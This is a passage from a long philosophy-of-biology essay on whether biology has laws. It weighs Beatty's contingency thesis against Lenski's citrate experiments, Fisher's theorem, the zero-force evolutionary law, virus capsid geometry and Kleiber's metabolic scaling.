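If every cell had been equally likely to produce a citrate user, about seven of the 17 should have come from the ancestor or the early clones. The probability that none would is well below one in a thousand. Blount, Borland and Lenski concluded that by generation 20,000 at least one mutation had made citrate use easier to evolve, and that it had not done so simply by raising the general mutation rate.

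*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) later explained how the trait arose. The cells already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was silent when oxygen was present. A mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a copy of the gene next to a promoter (a sequence that switches genes on) that works in oxygen. The cells could then grow on citrate, but only weakly. A further mutation let them take back succinate, a useful compound that they expel in exchange for citrate.

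These two changes are enough for a cell to use citrate fully. But according to Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, cells apparently could not take this two-step route until they had acquired earlier mutations. One of these helped the cells grow on acetate, a waste product of glucose, and also helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction. This is an example of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* links epistasis to contingency, because if every mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever came before it, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones.

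Competition mattered too. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton et al., 2018) found that weak citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the ancestor. But in the early generations, other cells gained far more from mutations that improved growth on glucose and would have outcompeted a rare citrate user. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful for a time, until further mutations made it slightly beneficial again. By then, large improvements on glucose had become scarce, so the weak citrate users survived long enough to evolve better citrate use.

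### Whether the long wait was an artefact

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that citrate use seemed rare only because of Lenski's conditions. They grew *E. coli* on citrate alone, or on citrate with a little glucose or glycerol that soon ran out, and left the cells in the same flask for at least a week instead of a day. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, and the first necessary mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations. Six of the 46 came from the strain Lenski had started with, each after 63 days. The mutations were the same kind as those in Lenski's population.

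In their review of the field, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reply that isolating these mutants took prolonged and intense selection focused on citrate. This seems a sufficient answer for strong contingency, which concerns what happens under the same selection pressures, because Van Hofwegen and colleagues changed the pressures. They showed that citrate use evolves readily when growth depends on it, but this does not explain why only one of 12 identical populations evolved it under identical conditions, or why only the later clones evolved it again.

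Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, have since renewed the argument. They point out that cells easily gain and lose duplicated genes, and propose that Lenski's daily routine favours the crucial duplication for part of each day and works against it for the rest. They note that Lenski used strain B, in which a gene needed for taking back succinate is damaged, while K-12, another common strain, has a working copy. If Lenski had started with K-12, they think, all 12 populations would probably have come to use citrate quickly. They put the chance of the two changes that strain B needs at about 1 in 10¹⁴ and estimate that about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by generation 33,000, so they would expect a single success after a long wait without any contingency.

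If they are right, citrate use did not require particular earlier mutations, although the 17 late successes and the absence of early ones would need another explanation. But their argument does not count against strong contingency. If success requires a mutation so rare that the whole experiment should produce about one, it is a matter of luck which of the 12 identical populations gets it. If K-12 would have behaved differently, the result also depended on an old accident in the ancestry of strain B.

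The citrate result has a different weakness as evidence for Beatty. His argument from functional equivalence requires different solutions to the same problem, but the other 11 populations have not evolved an alternative to eating citrate. They leave a large supply of food unused, and one of them may still evolve the ability to eat it.

Different outcomes are evidence for strong contingency only if the conditions were the same. In one population, cells that could not use citrate died out after living alongside cells that could for more than 10,000 generations. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that fitter citrate users had displaced them. They ran 20 replays from each of two frozen samples, one taken less than 500 generations before the extinction, and the cells that could not use citrate survived in all 40.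 These cells could even reinvade the population that had lost them. They concluded that an accidental disturbance to the flask had probably caused the extinction.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Michael Travisano and colleagues designed an experiment in 1995 to measure how far a population's past affects its later evolution. They took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose. One can write the fitness on maltose of population *j* from clone *i* as

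wᵢⱼ = μ + hᵢ + cᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the average of all 36 populations, hᵢ is the difference between that average and the average of the three populations from clone *i*, and cᵢⱼ is the difference between one population and the average of its group of three. A rise in μ over the 1,000 generations is adaptation. Variation in h is the effect of history, because the clones shared an ancestor and differed only in what had happened to them since. Variation in c is the effect of chance, because the three populations in a group had the same founder and conditions.

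The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, but the populations quickly converged on similar fitness, as Blount, Lenski and Losos describe. Selection therefore erased most of the effect of history on this measure. Several later experiments of the same type had similar results for fitness, although genetic differences often remained.

Selection does not always make populations with different histories evolve the same way, even in the same environment. *Tell Me Where You've Been and I'll Tell You How You'll Evolve* describes two populations of a virus that infects bacteria. Both had evolved to compensate for the same harmful mutation, but under different conditions. When researchers moved them to the same environment, one gained fitness and the other did not.

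### Lizards, woodpeckers and the aye-aye

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar features, lets biologists study whether evolution repeats itself over millions of years. The anoles of the large Caribbean islands are a well-known case. These small lizards come in several types, each suited to a particular habitat. Those that run on the ground have long legs, for example, and those that live on twigs have short legs and tails. The same types occur on different islands. In 1998 Jonathan Losos and colleagues showed that the closest relatives of a twig lizard are usually lizards of other types on its own island, so the types must have evolved separately on each island rather than evolving once and spreading.

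Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, also share a way of life: finding grubs inside wood and digging them out. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and reaches in with a long, bristly tongue, while an aye-aye gnaws with chisel-like teeth and reaches in with a long, thin finger. Birds have no teeth or hands, and primates have no beaks, so each lineage adapted what it had. This is a better example of functional equivalence than citrate because both animals solve the problem. However, it is not a strict test of strong contingency because the two lineages started out very different.

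Such examples do not show how common convergence is. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected a great many cases and holds that evolution can take many routes but reaches few outcomes. In *Evolution* (2010) he points out that the flagellar motor, with which many microbes swim, evolved separately in bacteria and archaea, two very distantly related groups. He suggests that microbes on other planets may therefore be more predictable than one would expect, contrary to Smart's guess that life elsewhere works differently. Blount, Lenski and Losos reply that one could make an equally long list of animals and plants with no counterpart, including elephants, chameleons and the platypus. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody can calculate how repeatable their evolution is without knowing how many other predators faced the same conditions and never evolved them, and that number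 is unknown.

Convergence can depend on history. Blount discusses sticklebacks, small fish that colonized Canadian lakes from the sea after the last ice age. In each of a few lakes, they independently split into two forms, one living near the bottom and one in open water. Other lakes with similar conditions have only one form. The biologist J. D. McPhail found that the lakes with two forms were those that the sea had flooded a second time, 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first, bringing in more fish. The split seems to be a repeatable result of this second flooding, which did not have to happen.

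### Which of Beatty's premises the reruns support

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. They found that populations evolving under the same conditions usually reach similar fitness, but are less alike in the traits behind that fitness and less alike still in their mutations. Populations also evolve more similarly when their ancestors were closely related. The reviewers chose the studies for variety and did not combine the results statistically, so the survey can't tell us how strong these tendencies are.

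The first pattern is partly a matter of logic. Many different mutations can disable the same gene, and changes in many genes can produce the same trait, so a broad description of the outcome will usually fit more populations than a narrow one. A broader description is also less informative, as with the weakened version of Bergmann's rule. Similarly, the fitness gains in all 12 of Lenski's populations are close to what anyone would expect from natural selection.

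Biologists often use an adaptive landscape to explain why close relatives tend to evolve in similar ways. This is an imaginary map on which genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours and height represents fitness. Selection tends to push a population uphill. If the landscape has only one peak, every population will eventually reach it, but if there are several, the outcome depends on where a population starts and which mutations come first. Close relatives start near each other, so they tend to climb the same peak. The reviewers admit that this explanation can become circular, because most of what biologists know about such landscapes comes from the experiments that the landscapes are supposed to explain.

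Beatty's argument depends on the premise of strong contingency, and the experiments show that strong contingency occurs. Besides the citrate users, the review cites five identical populations of algae that adapted to extra carbon dioxide in two very different ways. The premise is therefore true of some traits, and it no longer depends on reconstructions like Darwin's.

Beatty needs the premise that every distinctively biological rule is contingent in this way, and the experiments give much less support to that general claim. All 12 populations lost the ability to use ribose. Twelve trials are too few to prove that this loss was inevitable, since an alternative with a probability of 0.2 would fail to appear about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). But they make it unlikely that an equally good alternative was just as easy to reach. A defender of laws could reasonably ask Beatty to show, for each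 trait, that other outcomes were available.

Even a perfectly repeatable outcome may not amount to a law of biology. All 12 populations lost the ability to use ribose because the same mobile piece of DNA caused similar deletions in each. Their ancestor happened to carry that piece, and a bacterium without it might have kept the ability. The rule therefore covers the descendants of one strain in one kind of broth, much as Smart's rule about albino mice covers one branch of Earth's evolutionary tree. Shared history could explain why close relatives evolve the same way, so their repeatability is weak evidence that a rule would hold for organisms with a different history. Convergence between distant groups, as with the flagellar motor, is better evidence against Beatty.

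None of these experiments tests the rules that matter most to his argument. Lenski's bacteria reproduce asexually, so they cannot show whether sexual organisms would evolve Mendel's even segregation again. They also inherited the enzymes of the Krebs cycle from their ancestor, so they cannot show whether another lineage would have evolved a different way to get energy from food.

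## Whether evolution itself obeys laws

Evolution itself may follow laws even if every rule it produces is contingent, but biologists disagree on whether it does. *On predictions and laws in biological evolution* finds no generally accepted law specific to living things, and argues that any such law would probably come from the theory of evolution. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, but most turn out to be mathematics or chemistry when stated precisely.

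### Laws behind contingent rules

Sober grants Beatty that Mendel's rule is contingent. He writes I for the early conditions that caused the rule and "if P then Q" for the rule itself. P might be "this is a sexual organism" and Q "it divides its alleles evenly among its gametes". His argument then runs:

1. Conditions I obtained at some time in the past, but they might not have.
2. Because I obtained, "if P then Q" was true during a later period.
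3. So "if P then Q" is contingent on I.
4. Now take a longer statement, L: if I obtains at one time, then "if P then Q" will hold afterwards.
5. L can be true even if I never obtains, so the contingency of I does not make L contingent.
6. Beatty holds that evolution caused the rule, and scientists expect a non-contingent generalization wherever one thing causes another. So they should expect L, or something like it, to be a law.

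The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a claim about what caused a particular event does not entail any general law. Sober replies that she may be right about the meaning of "cause", but that this gives scientists no reason to stop expecting such generalizations.

Strong contingency seems to threaten L, because the same conditions can lead to different rules. Sober answers that L may state a probability. For Lenski's experiment, L would give the chance that a population founded from his clone and kept in his broth evolves the ability to eat citrate within, say, 33,000 generations. One success in 12 populations is compatible with such a law but is too little evidence to say what the chance is.

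Mitchell finds no logical error here but objects that the letter I hides what is special about biology. For Mendel's rule, I has to include everything that made even segregation an advantage and exclude every opposing selection pressure, as well as every accident, mutation or migration that could have cancelled the advantage. These conditions are numerous and unstable, and a very small difference in them could lead to a very different rule. Mitchell contrasts this with Fourier's law of heat conduction, which presupposes that the universe has not reached a uniform temperature. That condition arguably goes back to the first three minutes of the universe and is extremely unlikely to change, so physicists can safely leave it unstated.

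Sober is right about the logic, and Mitchell's answer does not show that L is contingent. But L achieves less than it seems to, because the same construction works for any accident that has a cause. Some series of appointments and hair losses made everyone on Hempel's school board bald, and exactly the same series would produce a bald board anywhere, but that does not give school boards laws of their own. And if the conditions I must include every circumstance that could affect the outcome, perhaps only one population in history has ever met them, and nobody could test L on a second. Sober gives good reason to think that evolution obeys laws, but he does little to show that biologists could state those laws in this form and use them.

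### Theorems as laws

Sober thinks biologists already have usable laws of evolution, but he considers them mathematical truths and calls them process laws. A process law meets the traditional conditions for a law, except that it need not be empirical. It must also describe how systems of a certain type change over time, so "Bachelors are unmarried" is not a process law.

His main example is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, fitness in a population increases at a rate equal to the population's additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. In the simplest case, the population reproduces asexually, so offspring are copies of their parent and all of the variation is passed on.

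Suppose that such a population contains 100 organisms of type A, which leave 1.0 offspring each on average, and 100 of type B, which leave 1.2. The mean fitness is 1.1. The next generation will contain 100 As and 120 Bs, so its mean fitness will be

(100 × 1.0 + 120 × 1.2) / 220 ≈ 1.109,

a rise of about 0.009. The variance in fitness among the parents was

0.5 × (1.0 − 1.1)² + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.1)² = 0.01,

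and dividing this by the mean of 1.1 also gives about 0.009. The division by the mean is needed because the generations are separate. It drops out when reproduction is continuous and fitness is a rate of growth.

The two numbers agree for any set of types. If type i makes up a proportion pᵢ of the population and has fitness wᵢ, and w̄ is the mean fitness, then its proportion in the next generation is pᵢwᵢ/w̄. The change in mean fitness is therefore

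Δw̄ = Σpᵢwᵢ²/w̄ − w̄ = (Σpᵢwᵢ² − w̄²)/w̄ = Var(w)/w̄.

Variance is never negative, so selection alone cannot lower mean fitness if each type's fitness stays the same. Mean fitness rises more slowly as the Bs take over and the variance shrinks.

This derivation uses no observations. Sober does not see that as a problem, because he thinks whether a process is lawful is a separate question from how we come to know its laws. The theorem supports counterfactuals. For example, if type B had left 1.4 offspring each, the mean would have risen by about 0.033 instead. Sober holds that Fisher's theorem governs populations as Newton's laws govern particles. He also says he and Beatty do not disagree about the facts. Both think evolution has no empirical laws, and Sober merely uses the word "law" more broadly.

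The choice of word still matters for explanation. On Hempel and Oppenheim's covering-law model, an explanation must include a law that is essential to the deduction. A mathematical truth is never essential, because the conclusion already follows from the other premises. Here the other premises are facts about one population: As leave 1.0 offspring, Bs leave 1.2, and both breed true. The theorem also isn't specific to life. If someone puts equal sums into two bank accounts, one paying no interest and the other 20% a year, the average growth factor of the money will rise from 1.1 to 1.109 after a year, for the same reason. Biologists can hardly do without such theorems, but the theorems are not the empirical laws that the model requires.

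Sober objects that if theorems do not belong to biology, then biologists who build mathematical models of evolution are not doing biology, which he finds a curious result. But he does think it odd that every attempt to state an evolutionary law precisely seems to produce a mathematical truth, whereas physics seems to have empirical laws. He suggests that the reason may lie in how biologists have chosen to build their models, not in evolution.

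### Whether living things are too varied for laws

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg thinks the reason does lie in evolution. As Sober describes it, Rosenberg's *Instrumental Biology* (1994) argues that biology has a single law, the theory of natural selection, and that selection keeps us from finding any others. Selection favours whatever does a job, regardless of how it is built. Some prey animals escape predators by running and others by hiding or growing armour, and the physical structures they use have almost nothing in common. Philosophers call a property multiply realizable when things with different physical make-up can have it.

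Rosenberg (2001) admits that structures with the same function need not differ in their causal behaviour, but he thinks they are overwhelmingly likely to, because selection does not distinguish between them. A rule about all wings or all prey would then cover more different mechanisms than human beings could ever sort out. Beatty had used functional equivalence to argue that the same pressures can produce different structures, whereas Rosenberg uses it to argue that biologists' categories group together things too different to share a law that we could discover.

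Sober replies that multiple realization could equally support the conclusion that biology does have laws. Suppose that every physical structure that gives an organism property P also produces, by physical law, some structure that gives it property Q. Then P always brings Q, however many structures there are. Sober does not endorse this argument, but uses it to ask how Rosenberg can reach the opposite conclusion while accepting that chemistry has laws, since chemical properties depend on physical ones in the same way. Rosenberg's argument therefore depends on biology being too complicated for us, and Sober objects that Rosenberg never explains how complicated that would be. Sober adds that even if a biological law rested on 10,000 physical laws, biologists could discover it without learning those first. His example is fitness. Fit zebras, dandelions and bacteria have hardly any physical property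 in common, yet biologists know a good deal about fitness in general, including Fisher's theorem.

Sober's example of fitness does not show that we can find empirical laws about properties with varied physical bases, because Fisher's theorem is mathematical and holds whatever makes organisms fit. Sober mentions this objection but sets it aside. Temperature would have been a better example. It involves different motions in a gas and in a solid, yet physicists have found empirical laws about it. Rosenberg would have to explain why the variety of living things is a greater obstacle to finding laws.

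The one law that Rosenberg allows, that fitter traits become more common, has problems too. He takes it from the biologist Mary Williams, who set out the theory of selection as a system of axioms. If fitness means the expected number of offspring, the law is false, because drift can eliminate a fitter trait. If it means the actual number, a fitter trait may still fail to spread, because the offspring do not inherit it or because mutation or migration cancels the gain. Williams and Rosenberg leave "fitness" undefined, but Sober points out that this does not remove the need to say what biologists mean by it.

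Rosenberg also thinks that rules about function and development support only sketches of explanations, which molecular biology must complete and correct. One of his examples is a rule about how fruit fly wings fold as they form. Lange (2004) replies that functional biology can explain something that Rosenberg's molecular explanations could not, even in principle.

### How things behave and how common they are

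Waters accepts that living things are varied but denies that this leaves biology without regularities. He distinguishes how common a kind of thing is from how things of that kind behave, which lets him divide a varied category into uniform ones. Genetic dominance is one such category. An allele is dominant over another if its trait appears in organisms that carry one copy of each. The geneticist William Bateson thought a dominant allele always contained something the recessive one lacked. But geneticists found alleles that are dominant over one alternative and recessive to another, and dominance turned out to have several molecular causes. Waters therefore treats the rule of dominance as a summary of several causal regularities, each of which applies to organisms that share some internal make-up. On this view, the variety that worries Rosenberg means that biology has many narrow regularities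 and few broad ones.

Waters also uses this idea against Smart, who had argued that biological rules implicitly refer to branches of Earth's evolutionary tree. Fruit flies that have two copies of an allele called w, and are otherwise normal laboratory flies, develop white eyes. Most fruit flies do not have this make-up. Waters expects that an organism from outside the species with the same make-up would also develop white eyes, and he reports that experiments with recombinant DNA have confirmed similar claims. Other regularities divide the species differently. For example, paired chromosomes often exchange segments in female fruit flies but not in males. So a creature in the Andromeda nebula would follow a regularity if it had the right make-up, and otherwise the regularity would not apply to it.

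This makes regularities very common. If a blade of grass has a single yellow dot, something in its make-up caused the dot, so there must be a regularity about blades of grass with that make-up. Waters accepts this, but thinks a regularity matters to science only if it explains a good deal or helps researchers investigate something else. The white-eye regularity applies to few flies outside laboratories, but geneticists used it to explain complicated patterns of inheritance and to locate genes on chromosomes.

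Beatty, who knew Waters's argument from a manuscript, agrees that there may be laws about how genes produce traits but denies that they would be laws of biology. The philosopher David Hull had already suggested the form of such a law: any organism with certain genes, in a certain range of environments and undergoing certain biochemical reactions, will develop certain traits. But a gene's effect depends on other genes, and a law that ignored them could become false as they evolve. Many biologists think, for instance, that a useful allele can become more dominant over time, as selection favours other genes that strengthen the effect of a single copy.

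A biologist can protect the law only by adding the other genes, and any relevant features of the environment, to its conditions. The surest way to know that these conditions are complete is to trace every chemical step from the DNA to the trait. Evolution could then make the law inapplicable but not false. But by that stage the law describes a chain of chemical reactions, so Beatty concludes that laws of gene expression become less biological as they become more secure.

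Beatty's reply is persuasive for gene expression, but it brings his thesis close to being true by definition. If he counts every rule that evolution could break as contingent, and every rule that it could not break as chemistry, then no discovery could show that biology has laws. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, rejects this way of dividing the sciences. He argues that the circulation of the blood is a biological process even if an organism turns out to be nothing more than a bag of chemicals. For him, a law is biological if it connects biological individuals, relations or processes.

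### The zero-force law

McShea and Brandon (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, propose a law meant to hold for all life, on Earth or elsewhere, whatever it is made of. They claim that in any system with variation and heredity, diversity and complexity increase on average when natural selection, other forces and constraints are absent. Diversity is the amount of difference among individuals. Complexity is the amount of difference among the parts of one individual, whether or not the differences are useful.

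McShea and Brandon illustrate the law with a new fence made of identical pickets. Pollen stains one picket, and a passing animal chips the paint on another. As such accidents accumulate, the pickets become more different from one another, although no force favors the differences. In a second version of the law, the tendency is always present, but other forces can oppose it, just as an owner can keep repainting the fence. They compare their law to Newton's law of inertia, except that an evolving system changes when left to itself.

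A random walk shows why this might be so. Suppose that two lineages start with the same body length, and that each becomes one millimetre longer or shorter in every generation, with equal probability and independently of the other. After one generation they are equally likely to be the same length or to differ by 2 mm, so the average squared difference is 2. Every generation adds another 2. After 50 generations the average squared difference is 100, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 10 mm. If the lineages start d millimetres apart, the average squared difference after t generations is

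d² + 2t,

so it grows from any starting point. A particular pair of lineages may still move closer together. *A quantitative formulation of biology's first law* uses random walks to calculate how likely diversity or complexity is to increase over a given time, and by how much.

In *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, Barrett, Clatterbuck, Sober and colleagues (2012) accept the result for separate populations whose traits drift in this way. They object that McShea and Brandon also apply the law to variation within a single population, where drift can have the opposite effect. For example, if half of the alleles in a finite population are A and half are a, and there is no selection, mutation or migration, drift will eventually eliminate one allele, so variation falls from its maximum to zero.

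McShea and Brandon answer that the population is under a constraint, because it cannot regain an allele it has lost. But they also count mutation as a force, so the law could apply only where mutation is neither present nor absent, which is impossible. Barrett and colleagues consider allowing mutation, but this makes the law false. If mutations are very rare, a population that starts half and half will still drift until it consists almost entirely of one allele. A thousand such populations would grow more different from one another, since about half would end up with mostly A and half with mostly a.

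Their second objection is that whether populations diverge under random selection depends on where they start. McShea and Brandon say that the law holds for all starting conditions, and they think it also covers populations that face different selection pressures, as long as the pressures are random with respect to each other. Suppose that the average adult height is 3 feet 1 inch in one population and 6 feet 11 inches in another, and that selection moves each towards a height drawn at random from between 3 and 7 feet. Two heights drawn this way differ by 1 foot 4 inches on average, so the populations will almost certainly become more alike.

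A narrower law survives, that lineages tend to diverge if they change randomly and independently, with no limit on how far they can go. McShea and Brandon insist that this law is empirical, since the world could have been different. But they also say that it rests on probability theory, and Fleming (2013), in *Quantifying the Zero Force Evolutionary Law*, derives it within George Price's mathematical framework for evolution and concludes that it is inherently true there. The random walk above likewise assumes only independent steps. Whether real lineages take such steps is an empirical question, but if they do, the divergence follows mathematically. The law is therefore in the same position as Fisher's theorem, and the fence example suggests that it is no more specific to living things.

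Barrett and colleagues offer a rival law, under which trait frequencies stay the same when there is no selection, drift, mutation or migration. They point out that a law about what happens when no causes act need not be trivial, since Aristotle thought that a moving object stops when nothing acts on it. But their own law is nearly trivial, because those four processes are the standard ways trait frequencies change.

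Biologists can still test predictions drawn from a mathematical model. According to *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’*, the zero-force law predicts that repeated body parts will become more different from one another unless selection prevents it. A competing theory, constructive neutral evolution, predicts that organisms will keep parts that have no function and so end up with more parts. *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* lists both theories, along with others based on selection, as explanations for why the most complex organisms have become more complex over geological time, and reports no consensus.

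### Statistical laws of variation

Creath defends two laws that imply much less about the course of evolution. The first is that any reproductive event has a non-zero probability of variation in heritable features. New species could not arise in the way Darwin described without such variation. The second is that the probability of a major variation that can itself reproduce is very much less than one. A major variation is one that affects the features biologists use to classify the species. If this second law were false, offspring would not resemble their parents closely enough for a species to last.

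Creath sets a lower standard for laws than Beatty does. Like Mitchell, he takes a law to be a generalization that implies non-accidental connections among particular events, so that people can infer one event from another. By this standard biology has many laws, including the rule that a bull will try to poke anyone who pokes it. He does not claim that any are universal, and he agrees with Beatty that a rerun of evolution would almost certainly end differently. He thinks his statistical laws help to explain why, since they make chance variation part of every act of reproduction.

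Beatty could accept nearly all of this and still deny that the two laws are laws of biology. No observation could refute the first, because any number of perfect copies is compatible with a non-zero probability of an imperfect one. It probably holds because no chemical process copies molecules perfectly, and in that case Beatty would assign it to chemistry. The second has more content, but it depends on how accurately organisms copy their DNA, which evolution can change. Half of Lenski's populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Major changes remained rare even in those populations, and a lineage that copied its DNA much less accurately would probably die out. Selection therefore helps keep the second law true, as it may for Mendel's rule, although the second law would be much harder for evolution to break.

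## Virus shells and metabolic rates as candidate laws

Critics of Beatty have also looked for laws where physics and geometry allow organisms little variation. Two of their candidates give definite numbers, which makes them easier to check than the zero-force law. One concerns the number of proteins in a virus's shell, and the other how an animal's energy use depends on its size.

### The geometry of a virus shell

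A virus carries its genes inside a protein shell called a capsid. A small virus has room for only a few genes, which must include the instructions for the shell itself. In 1956 Francis Crick and James Watson argued that such a virus must therefore build its shell from many copies of the same protein. Identical proteins that bind to their neighbours in the same way form a symmetrical structure. According to Twarock's *Mathematical Virology*, the roomiest shell of this kind has the symmetry of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces that looks the same after any of 60 rotations. It is made of 60 proteins in exactly equivalent positions.

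Most viruses have more than 60 proteins in their shells. In 1962 Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug explained this by supposing that the proteins' positions need only be nearly equivalent. Proteins in a ring of six stand at 60 degrees to one another, and proteins in a ring of five at 72 degrees. *Assembly and Maturation of a T = 4 Quasi-Equivalent Virus* explains that this difference is small enough for the same protein to fit into both rings with nearly the same contacts, provided that the rings of six lie flat and the rings of five bulge outwards.

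A sheet made only of hexagons can't close into a ball. Suppose a closed shell has p pentagons and x hexagons, with three faces meeting at every corner. It then has p + x faces, (5p + 6x)/2 edges and (5p + 6x)/3 corners. By Euler's theorem, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, which here reduces to p/6 = 2. So the shell has exactly 12 pentagons, however many hexagons it has.

The size of the shell depends on how far apart the pentagons are. To get from one pentagon to the next, take h steps from hexagon to hexagon in a straight line, turn 60 degrees and take k more steps. The square of the direct distance, measured in steps, is

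T = h² + hk + k².

Because h and k are whole numbers, T can be 1, 3, 4, 7 or 9, but not 2, 5, 6 or 8. Each of the icosahedron's 20 faces covers an area of T small triangles, and each small triangle has a protein at each of its three corners, so the shell contains 20 × T × 3 = 60T proteins. Twarock and Luque (2019), in *Structural puzzles in virology solved with an overarching icosahedral design principle*, give 12 groups of five and 10(T − 1) groups of six for every shell in the series. The smallest are:

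| h, k | T | Groups of five | Groups of six | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 12 | 20 | 180 |
| 2, 0 | 4 | 12 | 30 | 240 |
| 2, 1 | 7 | 12 | 60 | 420 |

### Whether the 60T rule is a law of biology

*Laws of biological design* (2010), a direct reply to Beatty, argues that the 60T rule is a distinctly biological law even if the existence of spherical viruses is an accident of evolution. The rule describes what a spherical shell must be like if one exists. It would not become false if every spherical virus died out, though it would then apply to nothing.

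The rule also seems to hold for shells that did not evolve naturally. *Comparative analysis of the extent of protein–protein interactions in icosahedral viral capsids* (Zimmerman, Rojas Labra and Reddy, 2025) covers 634 capsids, including some that researchers obtained by shortening a virus's shell protein. The shortened proteins of brome mosaic virus and norovirus can form shells with a different value of T, such as a shell of 60 proteins instead of the natural 180.

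But some viruses do not fit the rule. Twarock reports that virologists thought it universal for several decades, until better images revealed exceptions. The polyomaviruses were an early example. A shell with T = 7 should have 420 proteins in 72 groups, 12 of five and 60 of six. Polyomavirus shells have 72 groups, but every group has five proteins, which makes 360. In the human virus that *Biology of the BKPyV* describes, 60 of these groups have six neighbours each, and Caspar and Klug's theory requires groups of six in those places. A total of 360 would need T = 6, which the formula rules out.

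Other exceptions include the inner shell of bluetongue virus, which has 120 proteins and would need T = 2. The shell of Basilisk, a virus that infects bacteria, has 1,080 proteins of two kinds and would need T = 18. Both values are impossible. Basilisk fits the rule with T = 9 if one counts only the 540 larger proteins, but this leaves out half of the proteins in its shell.

Twarock accounted for the polyomaviruses by dropping the assumption that identical proteins bind in the same way everywhere in the shell. Twarock and Luque later accounted for Basilisk and many others with tilings that combine hexagons with triangles or squares. These advances replace the 60T rule with a longer list of permitted shells. In all the exceptions, the number of proteins is still a multiple of 60. This follows from the symmetry alone, because the 60 rotations carry any one protein to 60 different positions.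 Even this is an idealization for Basilisk, which is probably missing one of the 12 groups of five proteins to make room for an opening.

A defender could restrict the rule to shells that follow Caspar and Klug's pattern, with groups of five at the 12 corners and groups of six everywhere else. The rule would then have no exceptions, but it would be a theorem of geometry. The same polyhedra describe cages of carbon atoms, and their duals describe the domes of the architect Buckminster Fuller. Physics Today's *Thermodynamics explains the symmetry of spherical viruses* notes that a football has the same arrangement of 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons as one plant virus.

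Chemistry determines whether a particular protein will assemble into such a shell, and the proteins of some viruses do so even in a test tube. Why viruses have genes for such proteins is a question about evolution. Twarock argues that selection for efficient packaging has made viruses converge on icosahedral symmetry. But many viruses have helical shells, in which the proteins wind around the genes in a tube, and Crick and Watson's argument from scarce genes allows for these too. This looks like another case of functional equivalence. Beatty can therefore treat the 60T rule as he treated the Krebs cycle, assigning the geometry to mathematics and the assembly to chemistry, and counting the prevalence of icosahedral shells as a contingent outcome of evolution. *Laws of biological design* is right that the contingency of spherical viruses does not make the rule contingent. But the rule is false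 if it is stated for viruses in general, and the version that has no exceptions isn't specifically about viruses.

### Metabolic rate and body mass

The other candidate does not have such sharp gaps between permitted values. An animal's metabolic rate is the energy it uses per unit of time, and biologists usually compare animals at rest. Larger animals use more energy in total but less per gram. The relation has the form

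B = aMᵇ,

where B is the metabolic rate, M is the body mass and a is a constant. On Kleiber's law, the exponent b is 3/4. An animal with 10,000 times the mass of another should then use 10,000^(3/4) = 1,000 times as much energy, or a tenth as much per gram.

The physiologist Max Kleiber proposed the relation in 1932. It contradicted an older view that metabolic rate follows surface area, which would make the exponent 2/3 and the ratio in this example about 460. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026) reports that he had only 13 data points, for birds and mammals ranging from a dove to a steer. The best-fitting exponent was 0.74. He later popularized 3/4 as a convenient round figure and saw little point in arguing about the difference.

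In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist offered an explanation based on the branching networks that carry materials through the body, such as blood vessels. *Are Allometric Models Biological Laws?* (Li 2024) lists their model's three assumptions: the network fills the whole body by repeated branching, its smallest branches are the same size in every organism, and the organism spends as little energy as possible on distribution.

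The core of the derivation is short. Let N be the number of capillaries, the smallest blood vessels. Each delivers blood at the same rate in every animal, so B is proportional to N. For the branches to fill a three-dimensional body, the vessels must shorten at each branching in a fixed ratio, and this makes the length of the longest vessel proportional to N^(1/3). In large vessels, where blood moves in pulses, saving energy requires the total cross-section to stay the same after each branching. The volume of blood is then roughly this cross-section, which is proportional to N, multiplied by the length of the longest vessels:

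volume ∝ N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3).

If blood makes up a constant fraction of the body, M is also proportional to N^(4/3), and so

B ∝ N ∝ M^(3/4).

In the example above, the larger animal has 1,000 times as many capillaries, and its longest vessels are 10 times as long. It therefore needs 10,000 times as much blood, in proportion to its mass. Larger animals have fewer capillaries per gram because a larger share of their blood is travelling to or from the capillaries.

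### Evidence against a single exponent

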